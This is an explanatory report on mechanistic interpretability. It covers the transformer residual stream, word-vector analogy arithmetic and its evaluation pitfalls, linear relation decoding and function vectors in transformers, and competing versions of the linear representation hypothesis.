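# Concept directions in the residual stream of transformers, and how far they explain a model

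## The transformer and its residual stream

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: take the network apart into components, describe what each component does, and check the descriptions.

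This report concerns language models, which take a text and assign a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Most large ones use the transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers, which it revises step by step. Many human concepts, from a word's part of speech to the Golden Gate Bridge, seem to correspond to directions in the space of those lists. Understanding this claim requires a little vector algebra and an account of how the transformer computes the lists.

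### Vectors and directions

A vector is a list of numbers, called its coordinates. A vector with two coordinates can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Vectors inside language models have too many coordinates to picture, from hundreds in small models up to tens of thousands in large ones, but the arithmetic is the same. Two vectors with the same number of coordinates add coordinate by coordinate.

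The dot product of two vectors is the number you get by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. For (1, 3, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1) it is 0 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, so these two have lengths √12 ≈ 3.46 and √2 ≈ 1.41. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, here 4 / (3.46 × 1.41) ≈ 0.82. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling one of the vectors doubles the dot product but does not change the cosine, so ranking pairs of vectors by dot product can give a different order from ranking them by cosine.

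A direction is a vector with its length ignored. The usual way to write one is to scale the vector to length 1, which turns (0, 1, 0, 1) into roughly (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71). The dot product of (1, 3, 1, 1) with this unit vector is about 2.83, which measures how far (1, 3, 1, 1) extends along the direction. Multiplying the unit vector by 2.83 gives (0, 2, 0, 2), the projection of (1, 3, 1, 1) onto the direction. The remainder, (1, 1, 1, −1), is perpendicular to the direction. Any vector can be split this way into a part along a chosen direction and a part perpendicular to it.

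A basis is a set of vectors from which every vector in the space can be built in exactly one way, by adding up multiples of them. The coordinate axes form the obvious basis, but there are infinitely many others, and changing the basis changes a vector's coordinates but not the vector itself. Multiplying a vector by a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, means taking the vector's dot product with each row, so the output has one coordinate per row.

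### From a token to a prediction

To process the last token of the text "The capital of France is", a transformer first copies that token's row from its embedding matrix, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The number d is the model's width, which was 512 in the original transformer. The row for "is" is the same wherever "is" occurs, so word order must be represented separately. The simplest scheme adds a second vector that stands for the position. Other designs bring position in through the attention mechanism at every layer, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025).

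The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 12 layers, and the largest has 96.

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the need for it with a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The embedding of "it" contains no information about chickens or roads. The word refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired" and to the road if it continues "was too wide". A model that processes text from left to right doesn't have the continuation when it computes the vector for "it", so a useful vector would draw on both "chicken" and "road".

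An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. To settle how much position i draws on an earlier position j, the head compares the query of i with the key of j:

score(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) / √(width of the key)

Dividing by the square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that if the coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two vectors of width 64 has a variance of 64, and dividing by 8 brings the variance back to 1. The head then applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that sum to 1. It adds up the value vectors with these weights and multiplies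 the sum by a final matrix to bring it back to width d. Positions after i get no weight, because otherwise the model could see the tokens it is supposed to predict.

"Attention Is All You Need" describes a layer that concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the heads' outputs. They also separated two things that a head does. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves and in what form it arrives. With the attention weights held fixed, moving the information involves only matrix multiplication.

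The feed-forward part, often called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of hidden values, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width d. The original transformer had 2,048 hidden values and a width of 512. Each hidden value is called a neuron, and researchers disagree about how useful neurons are for interpretation. Without a nonlinear step such as setting negative values to zero, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the feed-forward part could compute much less. Newer models often use smoother functions for this step.

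Most current transformers normalize a copy of the vector before each of the two parts, attention and feed-forward, and leave the vector itself unchanged. In the classic version, layer normalization, the model subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. The original design by Vaswani and colleagues normalized the vector itself after each addition, so the sums below do not hold exactly for it.

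After the last layer, the model normalizes the final vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalized vector. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

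### The residual stream

Neither the attention part nor the feed-forward part replaces the vector it works from. Each adds its output to it. For one layer, at one position, the rule is

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

where the feed-forward part already works from the sum of the first two terms. The vector that this rule updates, one for each token position, is the residual stream. Applying the rule layer after layer shows that the residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus every output that the layers below have added, each with a weight of exactly one.

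*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the residual stream as "a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to". A layer reads by multiplying the stream's vector by a matrix and writes by adding to that vector. Elhage and colleagues, who called the stream a "communication channel", observed that it does no processing of its own and that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A head in layer 3 can therefore write something that no layer uses until layer 20. Each head's output covers only a small share of the available dimensions, often 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can write to separate parts of the space without interfering with each other.

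The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that use it. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that, halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions about a hundred to one, and so do the neurons above, which have to read what the lower ones wrote. They saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading information from the stream and writing back its negative.

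*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts in transformers, reports that mechanistic interpretability has converged on this picture. A known difficulty, noted in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), is that the vector grows as outputs are added, so each new output is smaller relative to the total.

Partly for such reasons, some designers have moved away from the plain sum, in which every output has a fixed weight of one. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares this sum with two newer schemes. Attention residuals give each earlier output a learned weight that depends on the content, while hyper-connections keep several parallel streams at each position. DeepSeek's current models use a form of hyper-connections taken from *mHC* (2025), according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In this form, a small matrix mixes the streams between layers. Its entries are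 never negative and each of its rows and columns sums to 1, so each stream inherits a weighted average of the old streams. *GHC* (2026) reports that several other recent large models use a variant without the mixing, in which each stream is still a running sum, but of weighted outputs. In all of these multi-stream models, a concept direction could lie within one stream or span several, a distinction that does not arise in an ordinary transformer.

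### An example of width 4

A toy model with d = 4, one layer and a vocabulary of two tokens, "Paris" and "Rome", shows the arithmetic. The numbers are invented, and normalization is left out. Suppose the vector at the last position of "The capital of France is" starts as (1, 0, 2, 0). Attention adds (0, 1, 0, 0), which can be thought of as information fetched from the position of "France". The feed-forward part then adds (0, 2, −1, 1). The unembedding row for "Paris" is (0, 1, 0, 1) and the row for "Rome" is (1, 0, 1, 0).

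| Stage | Residual stream | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| After attention | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| After feed-forward | (1, 3, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 88% |

A real model computes scores only from the final vector. The top two rows of the table show the scores that the same unembedding would produce if applied to the earlier vectors. The softmax converts the final scores of 4 and 2 into probabilities. Since e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and e² ≈ 7.4, "Paris" gets 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4) ≈ 0.88 and "Rome" gets 0.12. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both would not change them.

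Because the final vector is a sum, each score is also a sum of contributions from the embedding, attention and the feed-forward part. For "Paris", these are 0, 1 and 3, which give a score of 4. For "Rome", they are 3, 0 and −1, which give a score of 2. The feed-forward part's third coordinate cancels half of the embedding's third coordinate, a small example of the memory clearing that Elhage and colleagues suspected.

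Normalization complicates this calculation. Layer normalization, with its learned scale at 1 and its offset at 0, would turn (1, 3, 1, 1) into about (−0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58), and the scores would become 1.15 and −1.15. "Paris" would still have the higher score, now with a probability of 91%. But layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of the whole vector, so the size of each part's contribution depends on all the others. Elhage and colleagues leave out normalization because, apart from this division, one can merge it into the neighbouring matrices. This simplification is usually acceptable for tracing where a score came from, provided one remembers that the division rescales the contributions.

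The example also shows why single coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything. We can describe the same model in a new basis of four perpendicular unit vectors, pointing along (0, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, −1, 0). In this basis the final vector is (2.83, 1.41, 1.41, 0), and the unembedding rows are (1.41, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1.41, 0, 0). The scores are still 4 and 2, but the support for "Paris", which was spread over two coordinates, is now in the first alone. Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that if we rotate the stream along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the outputs do not change. This is a reason to look for concepts along arbitrary directions rather than along the axes, although it does not show that concepts are directions.

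### Parameters and activations

A transformer's parameters are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs: the embedding matrix, the matrices of the attention heads and feed-forward layers, the scales and offsets of the normalization, and the unembedding. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, and a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a range of under a billion to many trillions for current model families. About two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters are in the feed-forward layers. In the original design, for example, the two feed-forward matrices of a layer hold 2 × 512 × 2,048 ≈ 2.1 million numbers, and the four attention matrices hold 4 × 512 × 512 ≈ 1.0 million.

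Activations are the numbers that the model computes from a particular input. A text of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 residual-stream vectors at every layer, and a different text produces different vectors from the same parameters. Attention weights are activations despite their name, because the model computes them for each text, whereas "weights" on its own nearly always means parameters. The vector that starts the residual stream is also an activation, even though it is copied from a row of the embedding matrix, which consists of parameters.

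An activation affects the model's output only through the parameters that read it. The vector (1, 3, 1, 1) favours "Paris" because of the rows for "Paris" and "Rome" in the unembedding; if those rows were exchanged, the same vector would favour "Rome". Researchers can therefore start from either the parameters or the activations. Elhage and colleagues mostly multiplied out the parameters, because they expected such a crowded stream to be unusually hard to interpret directly. Researchers looking for concept directions usually start from the activations. They run the model on many texts, record the vectors, and look for the directions along which the vectors differ.

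## Relations between words as vector offsets, from word embeddings to deeper layers

Researchers found concept directions in word embeddings several years before the transformer existed. A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, much as a transformer's embedding matrix gives each token one row. In 2013 a group at Google reported that they could answer questions like "man is to woman as king is to what?" by adding and subtracting these vectors. The finding has held up, though in a weaker form than this famous example suggests, and several groups have since looked for its counterpart inside transformers.

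### Learning word vectors from neighbouring words

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two ways of learning word vectors, both now known as word2vec, after the software. Skip-gram predicts the words around a given word. Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) averages the vectors of the four words on each side of a word to predict that word. Neither method needs labelled data, because the words to be predicted are already in the text.

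In skip-gram every word has two vectors, as *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) explains. One, written w here, serves when the word is the one doing the predicting, and the other, written c, when the word is a neighbour to be predicted. The probability that word k appears near word i is

P(k | i) = exp(wᵢ · cₖ) / (the sum of exp(wᵢ · cₘ) over all words m)

A transformer ends with the same calculation, a softmax over dot products, but with the final residual-stream vector in place of wᵢ and the rows of the unembedding in place of the c vectors. Skip-gram has no attention or layers between its word vectors and the softmax, and it doesn't use word order.

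Training begins with random vectors. For each word in the text, the program picks a random window size between 1 and 10, takes that many words on each side, and adjusts the vectors slightly to make those words more probable. Because the window size varies, close neighbours count more often than distant ones. The formula sums over the whole vocabulary, up to a million words, so the program needs a shortcut. The first version used a tree of two-way choices. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced a simpler shortcut, negative sampling, in which the model only has to distinguish true neighbours from a few words drawn at random.

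After training, users generally keep the w vectors and discard the others. Words with similar neighbours, such as "school" and "university", end up with similar vectors.

### The analogy test

To answer "a is to b as c is to ?", the test takes the vectors of the three words and looks for

the word x, other than a, b and c, with the highest cos(x, b − a + c)

The difference b − a is the offset from a to b. If the offset from "man" to "woman" is the same as the offset from "king" to "queen", then adding that offset to "king" gives exactly "queen". Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had already reported this example in vectors from an older recurrent network.

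Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 such questions, now usually called the Google test set. They made short lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs within each list, so 68 pairs of American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. Five of the 14 relations concern meaning or facts, such as capitals, currencies, and male and female counterparts. The other nine are grammatical, such as plurals and past tenses. An answer must match the expected word exactly, so a synonym counts as a mistake.

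Skip-gram vectors with 1,000 coordinates, trained on 6 billion words of news, answered 65.6% of the analogy questions correctly. Random guessing would score close to zero. In a comparison using a smaller training text and vectors of equal size, skip-gram got 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the grammatical ones right, while the recurrent network got 9% and 36%. Individual answers varied a good deal in quality. Starting from "Japan is to sushi", the vectors gave "bratwurst" for Germany, "tapas" for France and "pizza" for the USA.

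### Why offsets arise

The main explanation starts from counts of which words occur near which others. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, illustrated it with "ice" and "steam", using counts from a text of 6 billion tokens:

| Neighbouring word k | solid | gas | water | fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(k given "ice") | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
| P(k given "steam") | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
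| Ratio | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 2.2 | −2.5 | 0.3 | −0.04 |

The probabilities themselves mostly reflect how common "water" and "fashion" are. The ratios show which words distinguish ice from steam. "Water" often occurs with both and "fashion" rarely occurs with either, and these two words have ratios close to 1.

Pennington and colleagues therefore wanted vectors from which one could recover the ratios. A vector space makes differences the natural way to compare two words, and a dot product with the neighbour's vector turns a difference into a single number. Dot products add, whereas ratios multiply, so a logarithm has to connect the two. This leads to the requirement that wᵢ · cₖ equal log P(k | i). Subtracting the equation for "steam" from the one for "ice" gives

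(w_ice − w_steam) · cₖ = log [ P(k | ice) / P(k | steam) ]

The offset between two words thus encodes the log ratio of each neighbour's frequencies near those words. For example, "she" might be five times as frequent near "queen" as near "king", and also five times as frequent near "woman" as near "man". "Throne" is about as frequent near "queen" as near "king", and about as rare near "woman" as near "man", so both of its ratios are near 1. If the two ratios match for every neighbour k, then queen − king and woman − man have the same dot product with every vector cₖ. With enough different neighbours, the two offsets must then be equal.

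GloVe (for "global vectors") fits its vectors to this requirement directly. It first counts how often words occur together, then minimizes the squared error between the vectors' dot products and the logarithms of those counts, with an extra number for each word to account for its overall frequency. Pairs that occur together fewer than 100 times get less weight. Pennington and colleagues showed that skip-gram's training objective, summed over a whole text, depends on the same table of counts, so the explanation also applies to word2vec.

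In real text, the ratios never agree exactly. For example, "queen" is also the name of a band, and "king" has no matching use. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) identifies three sources of error in the equation queen ≈ king − man + woman. The first is any difference between the neighbours that "man" and "queen" together predict and those that "king" and "woman" together predict. The other two arise because the words within each pair do not occur independently of each other. For a real set of vectors, the total error was smallest for "queen".

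If the offsets come from co-occurrence counts, they should also appear in vectors built from those counts without a neural network. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, built such vectors from Wikipedia. Each had hundreds of thousands of coordinates, nearly all of them zero, and each coordinate recorded how much more often than chance the word occurred with a particular neighbour in a particular position. With the usual formula, which adds and subtracts cosines, these vectors answered 45% of the Google questions and skip-gram answered 63%. With a formula that multiplies and divides the cosines, the count vectors answered 68% and skip-gram 67%. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the network preserves patterns already present in the counts and does not discover new ones.

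### How much the test shows

GloVe vectors with 300 coordinates, trained on 42 billion tokens of text, scored 75.0% on the Google set. But two categories that both pair capitals with countries make up 57% of that set's semantic questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, compiled a broader set called BATS, with 40 relations of 50 word pairs each. The relations are divided evenly among inflection (student, students), word formation (life, lifeless), dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, and facts about the world. GloVe vectors that they trained scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. Since the vectors were the same, the difference comes entirely from the choice of relations. Accuracy reached 20% on only three of the ten word-formation relations, and it was low on synonyms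 even though BATS accepts any of several correct answers.

There is a further problem with the rule that a, b and c cannot be the answer. Take four invented vectors: man (1, 0.1), woman (1, 0.5), king (3, 0.2) and queen (2.9, 1.6). Then king − man + woman = (3, 0.6), and the four words compare with this result as follows:

| Word | Angle to (3, 0.6) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| man | 5.6° | 0.995 |
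| king | 7.5° | 0.991 |
| woman | 15.3° | 0.965 |
| queen | 17.6° | 0.953 |

"Queen" ranks last of the four words, but the test still records it as the answer because the rule excludes the other three. In a vocabulary of only these four words, "queen" would be the answer whatever its vector was. A real vocabulary leaves many more candidates, so a correct answer there gives some information, but much less than the equation king − man + woman = queen implies.

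In the same example, the offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 0.4) and the offset from "king" to "queen" is (−0.1, 1.4). Their cosine is 0.997, so the two pairs share a gender direction, but the first offset is too short to lead from "king" to "queen". A step of 1.4 along the second coordinate would have led from "king" to (3, 1.6), where "queen" is the nearest word. A relation can therefore have a common direction and still fail the test when the exclusion rule is not applied.

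Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often the rule matters in real skip-gram vectors. Without it, the nearest word to b − a + c was c itself in 93% of cases and b in 5%, so adding the offset woman − man to "king" usually leaves you nearest to "king". (It was never a, unlike in the invented example.) Linzen also tested alternatives to adding the offset. Simply returning the nearest neighbour of c answered 70% of the plural questions correctly, since "bananas" is close to "banana" anyway. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still answered 45% of them correctly. Over all relations, the standard formula scored 60%, 36 points more than the nearest neighbour alone, so the offset contributes, but by an amount that varies widely between relations. Reversing the questions also changed the scores, although this only flips the sign of the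 offset. Accuracy for American cities and states fell from 69% to 17%, probably because many cities share a state.

Levy and Goldberg had given the algebraic reason why neighbours matter so much. For vectors of length 1, maximizing the cosine with b − a + c is the same as maximizing

cos(x, c) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, b)

The formula therefore gives a high score to words that are similar to b and c and dissimilar to a, and one large similarity can decide the outcome. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?", their vectors gave "Mosul" instead of "Iraq". In the count vectors, Iraq's cosine with England was higher (0.049 against 0.031), but Mosul's greater similarity to Baghdad (0.244 against 0.206) outweighed it. When they searched only for the word whose offset from c best matched the direction of b − a, skip-gram's accuracy on the Google set dropped from 63% to 15%. For "man is to woman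 as king is to ?", such a search tends to find a feminine word, but not necessarily a royal one.

The exclusion rule has also affected claims about social bias. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) removed the rule, and accuracy on the Google set fell from 74% to 21%. With the rule, "man is to doctor as woman is to" gave "gynecologist", and "he is to doctor as she is to" gave "nurse". Without it, both gave "doctor", which the usual software could not return because the word was in the query. The well-known query "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", which had given "homemaker", likewise gave "computer programmer". Nissim and colleagues do not dispute that word vectors contain human biases, for which other methods give better evidence. They also describe a 2019 study in which the researchers accidentally ran their queries backwards and still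 found the racial stereotypes they were looking for, by reading further down the lists of nearest words.

*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) measured directly whether related pairs in BATS, a set of word analogies, have parallel offsets. Offsets within a relation usually had a small positive cosine with each other, averaging 0.30 for inflections and 0.20 for facts about the world in word2vec. But some of this similarity doesn't come from the relation itself. If countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction, even from France to London. Randomly re-pairing the words within each factual relation lowered the average cosine only from 0.20 to 0.17.

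Fournier and colleagues therefore asked how well one can tell true pairs from shuffled ones by how parallel their offsets are. Their score, pairing consistency, is 0.5 when the two are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate completely. For inflections, they obtained these results:

| Vectors | Accuracy, input words excluded | Accuracy, input words allowed | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
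| word2vec | 69% | 10% | 0.85 |
| GloVe | 65% | 22% | 0.86 |
| BERT, input tokens | 57% | 2% | 0.82 |
| GPT-2, input tokens | 12% | 2% | 0.65 |

So the grammatical offsets are real, even where the stricter version of the test fails almost completely. For facts about the world, word2vec's pairing consistency was only 0.56, and for dictionary relations it was 0.54. There can be a direction from countries in general to capital cities in general without much of a direction linking each country to its own capital, and the two are easy to confuse when all the examples are correct pairs. The analysis also shows that real vectors fail for a different reason from the four invented ones, because the real offsets are about long enough but not parallel enough.

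Using more examples helps. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, replaced the single offset with an average over the other pairs in the relation, which dilutes the peculiarities of any one word. They also tried a classifier trained to recognize the right kind of answer, for example a capital city, and multiplied its probability by the candidate's similarity to the given word. For skip-gram vectors on BATS, the accuracies were:

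| Type of relation | One offset | Average offset | Classifier and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 61% | 70% | 87% |
| Word formation | 11% | 15% | 46% |
| Facts about the world | 27% | 35% | 44% |
| Dictionary relations | 9% | 10% | 15% |

The word-formation row shows most clearly that the vectors contained the information but a single offset was a poor way to extract it. Some dictionary relations cannot have a constant offset. For example, if adding v takes "up" to "down" and "down" to "up", then v must equal −v, so v can only be zero.

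### Relations inside transformers

The last two rows of Fournier and colleagues' table are for transformers. BERT (2018) is a Google model that reads text in both directions, and GPT-2 (2019) is a forerunner of GPT-3. Their input token vectors are rows of the embedding matrix, so, like word2vec's vectors, they don't change with context. GPT-2's vectors did worse than word2vec's on inflection but somewhat better on word formation, with a pairing consistency of 0.73 against 0.68. On facts about the world, they scored 0.51, which is close to chance. If a transformer represents "capital of" as an offset at all, it probably does so further up, after the layers have added their outputs.

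In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for vector offsets in deeper layers. They studied models from 124 million to 176 billion parameters on tasks such as naming capitals, capitalizing words and forming past tenses, using prompts that began with examples of the task. When they applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, the highest-scoring word was often first the subject of the question, such as "Poland", and some layers later the answer, "Warsaw". Much of this change came from a vector that a feed-forward layer added to the stream. In GPT-2 Medium, they took such a vector from a prompt about one country and added it to the stream in prompts about other countries, which raised the scores of those countries' capitals.

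This is closer to "king − man + woman" than one might expect of a network with so many nonlinear steps. It is also stronger evidence in one respect, because the model does the addition as part of its ordinary processing, whereas with word2vec the experimenter does the arithmetic. However, the finding covers only a few simple tasks, and the mechanism appeared only when the model had to recall the answer from training. When the answer was in the prompt, the model produced it by other means.

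An offset is the simplest map from a subject to its object, because it moves every subject by the same amount. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a more flexible kind, the affine map

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the residual-stream vector at the last token of the subject ("France") in a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). The matrix W and the vector b are specific to the relation. If W leaves every vector unchanged, the map simply adds the offset b. To find W, Hernandez and colleagues averaged the Jacobian of o with respect to s over a handful of examples. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describe how each coordinate of o responds to a small change in each coordinate of s. The Jacobian lens, described in a later section, reuses this idea for vocabulary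 tokens.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and also in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 13B. Their main measure was faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the linear map yields the same top token as the model. In GPT-J, 48% of the relations had a faithfulness above 60%. The clearest failure was the relation between companies and their chief executives. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies in the data, yet no linear method they tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The model retrieves these names in some way that is less uniform across companies.

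The successes support a weaker claim than the one about "king" and "queen", because a linear map can move each subject in a different direction. The map also has many more parameters than an offset. GPT-J has a width of 4,096, so an offset has 4,096 numbers and the matrix W has nearly 17 million. A map that large, fitted to a few dozen pairs, could reproduce them without representing any relation. Taking W from the model's own derivatives at a few examples and then testing it on other subjects largely rules out that explanation.

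Training frequency may help explain why these affine maps work for countries' capitals but fail for companies' chief executives. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared the quality of the maps with how often each subject and object occur together in the training text. This was possible for GPT-J and for OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the training data of both are public. Linear maps consistently formed once a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B's training data, or about 2,000 times in GPT-J's, regardless of when in training these occurrences came. Some rarer relations also had good linear maps, so the threshold is not a strict requirement. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the study's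 contrast between country–capital, a frequent relation with a linear representation, and company–CEO, a rare relation without one.

The result is a correlation, and something other than frequency could explain it. The models were also more accurate on the relations with good linear maps, and models learn frequent facts best. Even so, the result suggests caution about test sets full of famous examples, such as Paris, Rome and Tokyo, where linear structure is most likely to exist.

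Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a vector that represents a whole task. Their prompts listed several input–output pairs, such as words with their opposites, followed by a new input to complete. They recorded the average output of every attention head at the last token of these prompts. Then they scrambled the pairs so that the prompt no longer demonstrated a consistent task, and replaced each head's output in turn with its recorded average to see which heads restored the right answer. A small number of heads accounted for most of this effect. In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of ten heads to get one vector per task, called the function vector.

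Adding this vector to the residual stream in a middle layer makes the model carry out the task on a prompt with no examples. GPT-J's accuracy on a bare input word rose from about 5% to about 57% across six tasks, including opposites, capitals, past tenses and translation into French. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences unlike the prompts they came from, and Todd and colleagues could add some of them together to get a vector for a composite task.

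A function vector seems to select which operation the model performs, whereas a word2vec offset is itself the operation. In both cases, one adds a fixed vector and gets a related word. But for opposites, as with "up" and "down" earlier, no constant step can lead from each word to the other, so the later layers must use the same added vector differently depending on the input.

### Static word vectors and activations

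Word2vec gives "queen" the same vector in a sentence about chess as in one about the band, so that vector is an average over all such uses. In a transformer, only the starting vector is fixed, and the later vectors for the word change with the surrounding text and the layer.

Testing whether king − man + woman is close to queen inside a transformer therefore requires choosing a layer, a token position and a set of texts, and the answer may change with each choice. For this reason, Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location, definition of the feature and dataset. They see the difference between GloVe's scores on the Google set and on BATS as an early case of the same problem.

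The two kinds of vector have most in common at the output. Because a transformer's probabilities come from a softmax over dot products, the difference between two rows of the unembedding obeys the same rule as the offset between "ice" and "steam". If h is the final vector after normalization, and u_queen and u_king are the two rows, then

(u_queen − u_king) · h = log [ P(queen | text) / P(king | text) ]

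This equation holds exactly for every text, but it applies only to the last vector. If the odds of "queen" against "king" rise and fall from text to text just as the odds of "woman" against "man" do, the two differences between rows must have the same dot product with every h. This is the earlier argument with whole texts in place of single neighbours. Lee and colleagues point out that two widely cited theoretical explanations of linear structure in language models are also restricted to the last vector, though many researchers invoke them for middle layers. The evidence for directions in those layers comes from experiments.

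The methods for middle layers also look for different kinds of object. A word offset is a displacement that one adds to a vector to get another vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe that reads a concept off an activation is mathematically different from an offset, even though both are lists of d numbers.

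## What it means for a concept to be a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. The phrase was rare until a 2022 paper on superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions) made it popular. Lee and colleagues found five papers that had used it by the end of that year, some of them about psychology or animal behaviour, and 612 by December 2025. These papers differ in what they claim, and Yao and colleagues distinguish four versions of the hypothesis, each of which treats a concept as a different kind of mathematical object.

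### Four claims with one name

The displacement claim concerns pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". It holds if the activations h₀ and h₁ of every such pair satisfy

h₁ − h₀ ≈ v

with the same vector v each time. Offsets between word vectors are the original case.

The readability claim is that there are a vector w and a number b for which

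w · h + b

is positive when the input has the concept and negative when it doesn't. For a quantity such as a year, the expression should come close to the right value. A linear probe is a w and b that someone has fitted to examples.

The sum claim is about everything in the activation at once:

h = c + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ

Each vᵢ is the direction of one concept, xᵢ is the strength of that concept in the current input, and c is a constant vector. Sparse autoencoders, which learn such directions without labels, assume this form.

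The subspace claim allows one concept to take up several dimensions. The concept's contribution to h is always a combination of the same k vectors, x₁v₁ + … + xₖvₖ, and only the coefficients xᵢ change from input to input. A direction is the case k = 1. In some models, the days of the week lie on a circle, which requires k = 2.

A concept can satisfy one of these claims and fail another, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that in three pairs of inputs the concept moves a single coordinate from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 to 3. The displacement is constant, but the values 1 and 2 occur both with and without the concept, so no probe can read the concept reliably. Now suppose that one pair goes from (0, 0) to (1, 5) and another from (0, 3) to (1, −4). The first coordinate is always 0 without the concept and 1 with it, so a probe can read the concept, although the displacements (1, 5)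 and (1, −7) point in very different directions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make a similar distinction between linear representation (the sum claim) and linear accessibility (readability), and show that accessibility is the stronger requirement.

One problem with the sum claim is that sums ignore order. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the example of a network that has to reverse a list of numbers. If the network stored 2, 1, 7 as the sum of a vector for "2", a vector for "1" and a vector for "7", it could not distinguish this list from 2, 7, 1. Every combination of number and position could have its own direction, but doing the same for words and grammatical roles would take an enormous number of directions, and having separate directions for "chef as subject" and "chef as object"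 would hide what the two have in common.

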